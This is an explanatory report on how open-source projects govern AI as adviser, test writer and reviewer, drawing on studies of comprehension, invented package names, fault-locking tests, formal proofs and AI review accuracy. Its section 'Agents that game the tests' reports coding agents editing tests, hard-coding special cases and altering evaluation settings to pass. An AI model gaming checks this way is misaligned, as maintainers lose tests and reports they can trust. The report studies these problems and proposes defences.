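About 43% of the 40 projects in the first group ban AI from some parts of the work but allow it in others, for example by refusing fully generated pull requests or unverified security reports. Partial bans are therefore well established among projects that have considered the matter. Neither survey measured how any rule affected faults, so their results don't show whether these bans work.

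### The case for judging only the result

Some maintainers think rules based on AI's role miss the point. Yang and colleagues report that curl holds contributors to the same licensing and quality obligations "independent if AI is used or not". In Hora and Robbes's survey, the database project ClickHouse compares AI to a keyboard and does not require contributors to mention it. The maintainers of attrs, a Python library, write in their *Generative AI / LLM Policy* that they don't try to police how people produce pull requests because they realistically can't, but they insist that a human takes responsibility for every contribution and owns the copyright.

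This position has much in its favor. A member who loses a refund does not care whether a person or a model miscounted the hours. A role rule can also exclude good work, and it needs revising whenever the tools improve, while a requirement that the code be correct and that somebody answer for it does not go out of date. The aviation rules give the position some support, since they set no requirements for a code generator whose output somebody else has verified. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that a project whose real problem is too little time for review may add AI rules when its ordinary quality controls would have been enough.

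Maintainers cannot see quality directly when they decide whether to merge. They infer it from passing tests, a tidy description and perhaps an approving review. How much they can infer depends on where this evidence came from. If the same model wrote the code, the tests and the review, the agreement among them is weak evidence of quality, as the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues on tests written after faulty code suggests. Polish, once a rough sign of care, has also become less reliable. Yang and colleagues quote maintainers of the security tool Metasploit who received neat, well-formatted submissions that did none of what they promised.

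Accountability alone does not fill this gap. It gives contributors a reason to check their work, but it does not help them spot a mistake that both they and the model overlooked. It is also weaker for volunteers than for employees, because a project can do little to a stranger except refuse the next pull request. curl can rely on results partly because its automatic checks are extensive and belong to the project. A small project with a dozen tests, most of them submitted with the change, has much less to judge by.

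A project can accept most of curl's argument and still want one rule about roles. It can let anyone write code with any tool, as long as whatever wrote the code does not do all the checking.

### When one agent does everything

A stronger objection is that the roles are no longer separate. If a developer at the sports club has an agent do every step of the refund repair in one session and edits a few lines along the way, nobody can tell from the files afterwards who designed or typed which parts. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey of more than 80 organisations, found that most policies assume a person is directing the tool and few address agents that submit code on their own.

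The objection largely succeeds against bans on AI authorship. The *AI Usage Policy* in llama.cpp's contribution guide counts code as AI-generated even if a person edited it later. That definition is clear enough, but a maintainer can't see the first draft. Yang and colleagues describe a proposed format, Agent Trace, that would record which lines came from AI. It would help with contributors who want to comply, but anyone could still copy code from a tool that keeps no such record.

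Other role rules do not depend on knowing who typed the code. LLVM's beginner issues carry a public label, so contributors know before they start that AI is off limits, even if the project cannot always catch those who ignore the rule. Fedora's limit on AI as final judge applies to a decision made inside the project under a named account. The sports club could likewise deny its agents permission to merge.

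The club could also write its own tests for the refund deadline, including one for the night the clocks go forward. If the agent cannot change these tests and the club runs them on every pull request, it doesn't matter who wrote the code or how many jobs the agent did in its session. The agent can add more tests, but the club doesn't need to rely on them.

A project can govern mostly the roles it assigns, such as choosing the required tests, reviewing and merging. It has far less control over what happens on a contributor's computer, so a ban on AI for brainstorming or private review, like stb's, depends on contributors' honesty. Its control over reviewing is also incomplete, because a reviewer can paste a pull request into a chatbot and approve it based on the chatbot's output. LLVM expects contributors to be able to answer questions about their work, but they can have AI write the answers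 too. A maintainer who needs to know whether somebody understands a change to the login code may have to ask them in conversation.

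## AI as brainstormer and adviser

Project rules such as SourceHut's and JabRef's treat advice as a safer use of AI than writing code, on the assumption that a person who types every line has thought about every line. This is partly true, because people who write code themselves tend to understand it better. But they can also correctly implement a bad idea from AI, and the finished code then shows no sign that AI was involved.

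### How advice becomes a fault

Suppose the developer of the sports club's booking site asks a chatbot how to stop two members from booking the same court. The chatbot suggests checking whether the court is free and then, if it is, saving the booking. The developer writes the code by hand, tries it out alone and finds that it works. Later, two members book the same court at the same moment. Both checks find the court free, and the program saves both bookings. The error is in the chatbot's design, which the code follows exactly. Only a test with two simultaneous bookings would reveal it, and a developer who trusts the design has little reason to write one.

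The chatbot may also recommend an unsuitable library, such as one that its owner abandoned years ago, one whose licence conflicts with the project's, or one that ignores daylight saving time. It may also recommend a library that does not exist. The installation then normally fails and the developer loses a few minutes, but if an attacker has registered the invented name and published malicious code under it, the developer may install that code.

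A wrong explanation can do damage too. Suppose the developer asks what happens if the site sends the payment company the same refund request twice, and the chatbot answers that the company ignores the repeat. The developer therefore has the site resend the request whenever the connection drops. But the company pays every time, so some members get their money back twice. The tests miss this because they use a stand-in for the payment company, which the developer built to behave as the chatbot described. A person wrote both the code and the test oracle, but both now contain the chatbot's error.

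Nobody seems to have run a controlled study that gives developers good or bad design advice and counts the faults in the finished programs. The available experiments measure related things, such as how well people understand their code and how readily they accept suggestions.

### What people understand when they write the code

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison between AI as adviser and AI as author. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half, assigned at random, worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program themselves. Both systems used GPT-4.1.

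The agent group finished the first task faster and met more of its 15 requirements. The students then answered questions about their own code and could see only the snippets in the questions.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent group correct | Chatbot group correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions, page elements and style rules does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
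| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The first three differences are statistically significant. Guessing would have given 50% on the second question, so the agent group could barely recognise its own program. That may not matter much in itself, since the question largely tests memory. The third result is more worrying for a project, because someone who does not know what a piece of code is for cannot maintain it safely. The groups did equally well on the last question, though Balepur and colleagues suspect it was too easy.

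Next, all the students had 20 minutes to add features to their programs, this time with only the chatbot to help. The agent group scored 3.8 percentage points higher on average, but the uncertainty range runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so the experiment found no clear difference. Two effects may have cancelled out. In a statistical model, the agent group's better starting code raised its score by about 18 points, and its weaker understanding lowered it by about 20. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers could not assign understanding at random.

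The chatbot in this experiment was instructed to refuse anything beyond help with syntax, so it had few chances to recommend a bad design. The results support having people write code they will need to understand, but they don't show that AI's design advice is safe. The researchers also did not test whether either group's code was secure.

Students did not much like the restriction. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chatbot group rated its desire to use an agent for future tasks at 3.9 and its desire to use the chatbot at 2.7. Five students in the group tried to persuade the chatbot to write the code for them.

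Limiting AI to advice can also slow developers down considerably. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared two modes of GitHub Copilot, one that answers questions and one that works as an agent. The 24 developers worked on existing code that was new to them, and those using the agent took 61.7% less time on average. However, the agent's code was not significantly more correct, and its users drifted from collaborating with it to passively supervising it.

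### How readily people accept suggestions

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a study at Saarland University in Germany, compared AI with a human partner. Nineteen students worked on the same password manager, 12 in pairs and seven alone with Copilot. The researchers identified episodes in which a student tried to fill a gap in their knowledge, and recorded how each one ended. Students accepted a contribution without fully understanding it in 28% of the episodes with Copilot, compared with 12% of those between humans. One student reasoned, "If GitHub Copilot says so, it'll be right."

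The percentages exaggerate the difference in blind acceptance. Human pairs had 35 such episodes per session and Copilot users had 18, so the pairs accepted something on trust about four times per session and the Copilot users about five times. The gap was larger for episodes that ended with understanding, with about 22 per session for the pairs and 10 for the Copilot users. Copilot users missed out on many of the small questions that people ask a colleague in passing.

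Copilot did help in one respect. Most of its users did not know the database library and forgot the command that saves changes permanently. After Copilot suggested the command in one function, they realised that the other functions needed it too.

The study is small, and one person classified the episodes, although four others checked a sample. Copilot offered only code completions at the time, so it was closer to an author than to an adviser one can question. In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, whose group ran the study, blames complacency, with people assuming the output is probably good enough even though they know AI makes mistakes. A fluent explanation from a chatbot could easily have the same effect, but the study did not test that.

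### Which uses of AI preserve learning

A project also needs people who will be able to find faults next year. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which 52 developers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used before. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors, and had not completed the tasks significantly faster.

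The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of working:

| How participants used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
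| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or confirm their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The third row is the brainstormer role as this report defines it, and it did well on both score and time. But the role alone does not explain the results. The two people with the highest scores let AI write the code, while the lowest scores came from people who kept asking it to troubleshoot or check their work. The groups are tiny and the participants chose their own way of working, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found, in an experiment with logic puzzles, that people improved more if they put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves. How often they asked AI for help made no difference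 after accounting for that effort.

Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also show how hard it is to enforce a limit on AI. In the first, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The participants were unsupervised, paid crowd workers, and volunteers who care about a project may behave better. Still, a rule that allows questions but forbids generated code will probably be broken regularly, since people can ask for either in the same chat window.

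### Invented packages

Developers get most libraries as packages from public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can register an unclaimed name there, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can therefore ask AI models for code, note any nonexistent packages it uses, and register malicious packages under those names. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

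*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) has the newest measurements of how often models invent package names. In April 2026, Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and in November checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. In an earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in the new test, from DeepSeek, did about as well as the commercial ones, but the best rate has hardly changed since 2024.

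Most invented package names do no harm. Of the 2,282 that Churilov found, people registered 25 within about six months. If those 25 came up as often as the rest, about one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a package registered under an invented name. Not all of the 25 were attacks, since researchers and defenders also reserve names, but at least one contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Installing a single malicious package can do harm because it runs the attacker's code on the developer's machine.

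How often a model invents package names depends heavily on the request. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested models that run on a developer's own computer and found that they invented packages at rates of 0 to 10% on routine requests and 40 to 73% on requests designed to provoke a made-up name. A developer who asks for a library for an obscure purpose may be closer to the second kind of request than they realise.

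Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up, and such agents might avoid the problem. A chatbot that answers from memory may be a worse adviser in this respect than an agent with access to the registry, but an agent that installs whatever it finds would also install the attacker's package. Asking a second chatbot helps only partly, because all five models invented the same 104 names, about 5% of the total. Looking a name up in the registry is also quicker than asking another chatbot.

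### Fewer kinds of design

People who ask the same adviser may end up with the same ideas. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested this with 20 student programmers, who each solved two tasks with Copilot's chat and two without outside help. With AI, they spent less time generating ideas and reported fewer creative moments. Their code worked better, but their solutions to algorithmic problems were more alike. The researchers did not find this increase in similarity in tasks that asked for the design of an application or feature, which are closer to what a brainstormer does in a real project.

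In the study, participants who came up with their own ideas and used AI to implement or verify them had more creative moments and more varied solutions than those who left the thinking to AI. This also counts against the belief that AI should supply the ideas while people write the code. However, participants chose how to use AI, so the study doesn't prove that their approach caused the difference.

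Research outside software finds a similar narrowing. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six results from 1,017 participants and found that the ideas of people working with AI were about 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. How the AI behaves seems to matter, though. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people produced more diverse ideas with an AI that asked them questions than with one that gave them a finished answer.

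Similar designs are not necessarily worse, because the usual solution to a common problem is often the one that people have tested most. A small club, for example, doesn't need an original login system. Narrowing the range of designs does harm when a project has an unusual requirement, such as a refund deadline set by the time on the clock rather than by a number of hours. It could also give many projects the same weakness. No controlled study appears to have compared professional teams choosing a design over weeks with and without AI advice, or tested whether narrower choices lead to more faults.

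### What to allow and what to check

A project can reasonably allow AI to suggest designs, explain code and recommend libraries. A ban would be almost impossible to enforce, and people who ask about concepts and then do the work themselves seem to learn well. It makes sense to encourage contributors to write down their own idea first, and to ask the AI for several options with their drawbacks instead of one answer. The evidence for these habits is only suggestive, but they take little effort.

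The project should then require a person to verify every new dependency, meaning any outside package that the code needs. Raj and Sahu propose an automatic check that the name exists in the registry, and this is a good first step. It cannot be the only one, because a slopsquatted package does exist. They therefore add a second filter based on the package's name and registry data. A person should also:

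- find the exact package name in the library's own documentation, not in the chatbot's answer;
- look at the package's age, its owner and its recent releases;
- check that its licence suits the project;
- try it on the case most likely to go wrong, such as the night the clocks change.

For each design choice, the contributor should record in a few sentences the reason, the alternatives considered, and a source for any fact the design depends on. A chatbot's recommendation does not count as a reason. For the refund requests, the developer would have to cite the payment company's documentation, and would probably discover there that repeating a request pays the refund twice.

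The record would help less with the double bookings, because the developer could honestly write "we check that the court is free before saving", which sounds sensible. But a reviewer who reads that sentence can ask what happens when two members check at once, which is much harder to think of from the code alone. Asking this would also expose the flaw if an AI system had deliberately steered the developer into it.

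## AI as test writer

Safety standards treat a tool that tests code as less risky than one that writes it, because a test never ships to users. But a weak test can miss a fault, and a test that expects the wrong result can make a fault harder to remove. The risk depends largely on where the AI gets the expected results for its tests.

Developers differ in how far they trust AI to write tests. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, found that respondents hand many routine tasks to AI but seem unwilling to give up control of unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program. It also cites a study in which 61% of respondents used AI to generate tests.

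### The oracle problem

AI can easily write a test's inputs and the code that runs them, but to write the test oracle it has to know the right answer. Computer scientists call this the oracle problem. It hardly arises with crashes, because a crash is wrong in almost any program. The problem is much harder for logic bugs, where a program breaks the often unwritten rules for how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect.

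Suppose the sports club charges £20 per session and takes £10 off when a member books 10 or more sessions at once. The core author writes this function:

```python
def total_price(sessions):
    price = sessions * 20
    if sessions > 10:
        price = price - 10
    return price
```

The comparison should be `>= 10`. As written, a member who books exactly 10 sessions pays £200 instead of £190. The developer now asks an AI model to read the function and write tests for it. The model picks sensible inputs, including the boundary, and works out the expected results from the code:

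```python
assert total_price(5) == 100
assert total_price(10) == 200
assert total_price(12) == 230
```

All three tests pass, although the second records the wrong price as correct. The tests also run every line of the function, so a coverage tool, which measures how much of the code the tests run, reports 100%. If a developer later corrects the comparison, the second test will fail, and the developer may conclude that the correction broke something.

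If the model instead sees only the club's pricing rule, it has to calculate the price for 10 sessions from that:

```python
assert total_price(10) == 190
```

This test fails on the faulty function, exposing the mistake. The same model could have written both versions. But the second depends on a clear rule. If the club had promised "£10 off large bookings", neither a model nor a person could work out what 10 sessions should cost.

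In an experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, models caught fewer faults once they had seen the code, which suggests that the same thing happens in practice. Adding the description to the code improved results by only about two percentage points. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not close the gap. Both sets of tests ran at least 95% of the lines on average, so coverage did not explain the gap either. The difference probably lay in the results the tests expected.

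### How often tests lock faults in

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured the problem in three large Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). The researchers took 145 merged pull requests and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. For each fault, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, read the faulty change and wrote a test, which the researchers ran on both the faulty and the correct code.

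| What the AI-written test did | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed only on the faulty code, locking the fault in | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passed only on the correct code, revealing the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passed on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Failed on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so calling the function with its default settings caused an error, and the AI-written test required that error. Between 83% and 91% of such tests still required the faulty behaviour at the end of the project history studied.

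The experiment tested the model under unfavorable conditions. The model had no description of the change's purpose, and it revised each test up to six times to make it pass on the faulty code. Common test-generation tools work in much the same way and would have discarded the few tests that revealed a fault, because those tests failed. A stronger model given a description of the change would probably do better.

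A description of what the code should do doesn't guarantee that a model's tests will find faults, though. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received explicit specifications and even inputs that triggered the faults, but their tests detected at most about 30% of the faults in AI-written code. That figure applies to difficult faults, since the study excluded trivial ones.

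Other weaknesses have faded. In 2024, *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* found that for 87% of faults the models produced no valid test, often because the tests did not compile. Today's models usually write tests that run, but a test that runs and passes can be more misleading than one that doesn't compile, because it can treat a bug as correct behavior. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, published later in 2024, found that the expected results in AI-written tests mainly reflected what the program did rather than what it should do.

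### Measuring tests by planting faults

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A tool makes a small change to the code, called a mutant, such as turning `<` into `>`, and runs the tests again. If a test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Take the corrected discount function, with `>= 10`, and two tests, for 5 and 12 sessions. Suppose the tool creates three mutants:

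| Mutant | 5 sessions (expected £100) | 12 sessions (expected £230) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge £21 per session | £105 | £242 | Killed |
| Add £10 instead of subtracting it | £100 | £250 | Killed |
| Replace `>=` with `>` | £100 | £230 | Survives |

The two tests catch two of the three mutants, a score of 67%, although they cover every line. The third mutant survives because neither test checks the boundary. Adding a test for 10 sessions raises the score to 100%.

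Real projects can have surprisingly low mutation scores. Charoosaei and colleagues report that SciPy's existing tests killed 12,032 of 20,544 mutants, a score of 58.6%. Qiskit scored 54.0% and pandas 16.0%. The researchers selected changes that the existing tests did not fully cover, so the projects as a whole probably score higher. Some surviving mutants are also not faults, because the altered code behaves the same as the original. In SciPy, AI-written tests detected 3,483 of the 8,512 survivors. If only those survivors and the killed mutants count, SciPy's score rises to about 78%.

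Mutation testing cannot show whether the original code was right. If the tool mutates the faulty discount function in the same three ways, except that the third mutant now replaces `>` with `>=`, the three tests that AI wrote from the code kill every mutant and score 100%, even though the third mutant is the corrected function. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) similarly warns that the link between coverage and fault detection comes from tests written for correct code, and that models given faulty code often write tests that expect the faulty behavior.

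*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends deliberately breaking the code to see whether a test fails, especially if the same agent wrote the code and the tests and also judges the results. An agent can quickly find good places to break the code. Breaking it exposes tests that pass whatever the code does, but a person still has to compare the tests' expected results with the specification.

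*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) found Claude's tests broadly comparable to human ones by this and three other measures. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reached a less favourable result after analysing about 180,000 AI-written test files and 25,000 human ones without running them. The AI tests covered a wider variety of edge cases, but 11.6% of their assertions, the lines that state the expected result, were unclear, compared with 1.5% in human tests. A program classified the assertions, so some of those it marked unclear may be sound, but an assertion that is hard to classify is probably also hard for a maintainer to check.

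### People testing with and without AI

In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues (2025) had 30 master's students spend an hour testing a Java library with tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The library contained 37 planted faults. The paper compares the students' results with those of 48 people who did the same task without AI in a study published in 2012.

| Average per person in one hour | With AI | Without AI |
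|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Faults found | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| False alarms | 5.1 | 2.7 |

The AI group had almost twice as many false alarms, which are tests that fail although the code is right. It also wrote more than twice as many tests, so the rate was about 9% of tests with AI and 10% without. But somebody has to investigate each false alarm, so a higher count means more work even at a similar rate. More tests did not always help. One student in the AI group wrote 31 tests, all for similar classes in Java's own library instead of the intended code.

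The groups worked more than a decade apart, and students could withhold their results, so AI may not account for the whole difference. Unlike in the discount example, neither the participants nor the AI could copy expected results from the code, because they had the library's documentation and a compiled copy but not its source. The results therefore support using AI to write tests from documentation, but they reveal little about asking AI to read a function and test it.

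*Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (Fang, Asoulin-Handelman et al., 2026) compared ten students who could have a general AI assistant write tests with eight who used an AI tool that only pointed out behaviour they had not yet tested. Both groups had the requirements in writing. On the two tasks, average mutation scores were 84.9% and 91.5% with the general assistant, and 79.2% and 80.8% with the advice-only tool. Neither difference is statistically significant, but with only 18 students the study could easily have missed a real one. The study had no group without AI.

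Students using the general assistant wrote more tests, but half of these students never ran their tests or looked at the results on the first task, and 40% didn't on the second. Among students using the advice-only tool, the figure was one in eight on each task. A project that accepts AI-written tests should therefore run them itself rather than assume the contributor has.

### Agents that game the tests

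An agent told to make a failing test pass can change the test instead of correcting the code. Suppose the club tests its refund deadline with a booking for Sunday, 29 March 2026, just after the clocks go forward, and expects a refund. The agent could change the expected result to "no refund" or delete the test. It could also add a line that refunds every booking for 29 March 2026. The unchanged test would then pass, but the site would still wrongly refuse refunds when the clocks go forward the next year.

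In October 2025, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published ImpossibleBench, which measures how often coding agents cheat to pass tests. It alters the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. An agent that follows the task fails these tests, so every pass is cheating. In one version built from SWE-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the tasks. Agents edited tests, wrote special cases for them and redefined what "equal" meant. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero. Making them read-only prevented edits but not special cases.

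How often models game their scoring varies widely with the setting. The evaluator METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 did so in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% on a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested this was partly because the model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. Both measurements are more than a year old, and neither gives a reliable rate for current agents on ordinary work. The problem still exists, as OpenAI has since reported agents that altered the settings of their own evaluation.

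An agent that writes code should therefore not be able to change the tests that decide whether the project accepts it. A few hidden tests would also catch code that handles only the cases in the visible tests, for example by repeating the refund test with the date the clocks change in 2027. An open-source project cannot easily hide tests in a public repository, but a maintainer can run a few private ones before merging.

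### Machine-checked proofs

Writing formal proofs is the strongest form of this role, because a proof can cover every possible input, while a test checks only one. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

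These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the researchers used software to turn these tests into formal statements, which Claude then had to prove. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test entry points and inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

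*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes more proofs than anyone could read, but nobody has to read them because a program can check them. A formal proof is a chain of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A proof checker, an ordinary program with no AI in it, examines every step and rejects the proof if one is invalid, whether the writer was careless, confused or dishonest. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models, since the checker rejects any nonsense and the agent has to try again. People still have to trust the checker, but it is small, and they can use the same one for every proof.

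People also have to check what the proof is about. The faulty discount function never crashes, and it never charges more than £20 per session. Claude could prove both properties, and the checker would rightly accept the proofs, while members who book 10 sessions go on paying £10 too much. The property that matters is:

For every whole number n ≥ 10, total_price(n) = 20n − 10

This property is false for the faulty function, because total_price(10) returns 200 instead of 190, so no valid proof exists. But someone who knows the club's prices has to state the property, or at least read it and notice if it mistakenly says n > 10.

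Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that a verifier can accept a program without checking that its result is correct. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using a method from earlier research. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% included no formal condition on their result, and only 1.9% included one tied to a separately defined specification. The example in the prompt had no condition on its result either, so these figures reflect the method more than the model's ability.

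The researchers' own system required that link to a specification in every program, yet 11.5% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. A specification can be too weak to rule out incorrect programs. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification accepts any non-negative number, so a function that always returns 0 passes.

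Even a sensible property can leave much of a program's intended behavior unspecified. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* quotes one of the main theorems for a verified compression library, which guarantees that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged could satisfy the same theorem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification and the assumptions becomes the difficult part. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the Dafny results support their conclusion.

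### A rule for AI-written tests

One model may write both the code and its tests, but it should write the tests from the description, in a new session that does not contain the code. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the same model wrote the code and the tests in both arms, and this separation alone nearly doubled the share of difficult faults caught, to 25%. Requiring a different model would be harder to enforce and might achieve less if that model also read the code first. However, tests that miss three quarters of difficult faults are not a sufficient check. The project should also not count them as an independent check, because the model may misread the description in the same way when it writes the code and the tests.

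A workable rule could read:

- AI may write any number of tests. For behaviour that matters, such as payments or logins, a person first writes down a few examples with their correct results.
- A person compares the expected results with the description, especially at boundaries. A passing test or a high coverage figure is no substitute.
- The agent that writes the code cannot change accepted tests. Any such change goes into a separate pull request, which a maintainer has to approve.
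- For a machine-checked proof, a maintainer approves the stated property and its assumptions. Nobody needs to review the proof itself.

Tests that AI writes from existing code are still useful when a developer wants to reorganise a program without changing what it does, because they record its present behaviour. The project should label these tests as records, so that when one fails after a correction, the developer looks up the rule before changing the code back. When somebody fixes a bug, AI can work from a better source than the existing code. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) points out that the developer then has the bug report and the fix, which contain what a model needs to write a precise test. For the discount, a member's complaint that 10 sessions cost £200 would supply the input and, with the club's price list, the correct answer.

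## AI as reviewer

An AI model can read a proposed change and comment on it within minutes, for a few cents. The project has to decide how much depends on the verdict, and there are three main arrangements:

- AI comments on the change, and a person reads it and decides.
- AI screens the changes first, and a person reads only some of them.
- AI approves changes alone, and they merge without anyone reading them.

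AI can screen code changes in two ways. It can return the changes it rejects to their authors, so that people read only the ones it accepts and no change merges without a person reading it. It can also approve changes on its own and leave people to read only the ones it rejects, but then any problem it misses goes straight to users. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more cautious version of the second method, in which AI reviews every change and a named person then decides whether a human should review it too.

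### Missed faults and false rejections

The share of submissions that are faulty partly determines whether missed faults or false rejections do a project more harm. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of faulty changes and rejects 5% of correct ones. If 40 of the sports club's next 100 changes are faulty, the reviewer misses 8 of them and wrongly rejects 3 correct ones. If only 2 are faulty, it misses fewer than one on average but wrongly rejects about 5, and three quarters of its rejections are mistakes.

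If a missed fault creates ten hours of work for the club and a false rejection creates one, then with 40 faulty changes, missed faults create 80 hours of work and false rejections 3. With 2 faulty changes, the totals are 4 hours and about 5. A project with careful contributors therefore has more reason to worry about false rejections, except in places such as the login code, where one missed fault could create far more than ten hours of work.

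### How often AI rejects correct code

Older models often misjudged code. Cihan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 492 short AI-written programs with descriptions of what they should do, and it judged 68.5% of them correctly. It also rejected 58% of 164 reference solutions that had all passed their tests.

Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five models rejected even more correct programs when they had to explain the verdict and propose a fix. Farrag's *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) repeated the experiment in November with six models from six companies. Each model judged short programs, some correct and some faulty, against a written requirement.

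| Correct programs rejected | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Repeat, with the original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Repeat, after checking labels against stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Repeat, after also correcting labels by hand | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same Python programs and the same scoring, so the drop from 60.7% to 20.3% comes from the newer models and their different settings. The last two rows also include Java programs. Most of the further drop probably comes from the labels, because many of the programs labelled correct were faulty.

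Some of the wrong labels had survived because of a simple mistake in a widely used set of exercises, Mostly Basic Programming Problems. In the version that Jin and Chen released, each test had this form, shown here with the club's discount:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(10) == 190
```

These lines define a check but do not run it. Unless another line calls it, such as `check(total_price)`, Python never reaches the assertion, and any program that loads will pass. Without that call, all 533 programs labelled correct passed, and so did 252 of those labelled faulty. When Farrag ran the assertions, 507 of the programs labelled correct passed, and none of those labelled faulty did.

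The 533 entries also contained only 91 different programs labeled correct, each repeated about six times. Eight of these programs failed stronger tests, and they accounted for 46 entries. A model that correctly rejected all 46 would have been scored as making 46 false rejections.

Farrag then searched for inputs that made the remaining "correct" programs fail, and found faults in 79 that had passed the first check. Many of the Java programs, for example, failed when a number grew too large. The AI reviewers had often pointed out the same fault that Farrag later confirmed. Farrag mainly searched programs that a model had rejected, so other faulty programs may still count as correct, and the final rates of 3.7% and 5.9% may be slightly too low.

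The models missed very few faults, accepting 1.0% of faulty programs when they gave only a verdict and 0.8% when they also explained and fixed. What the longer review adds is something a developer can check. One model, for instance, traced a function for the greatest common divisor with the inputs 35 and 21, and showed that it would go on calling itself with the same numbers forever. Farrag projects the results for 100 submissions:

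| Per 100 submissions | 10 faulty: verdict only | 10 faulty: explain and fix | 30 faulty: verdict only | 30 faulty: explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Faulty programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | none | 9.2 | none | 27.7 |

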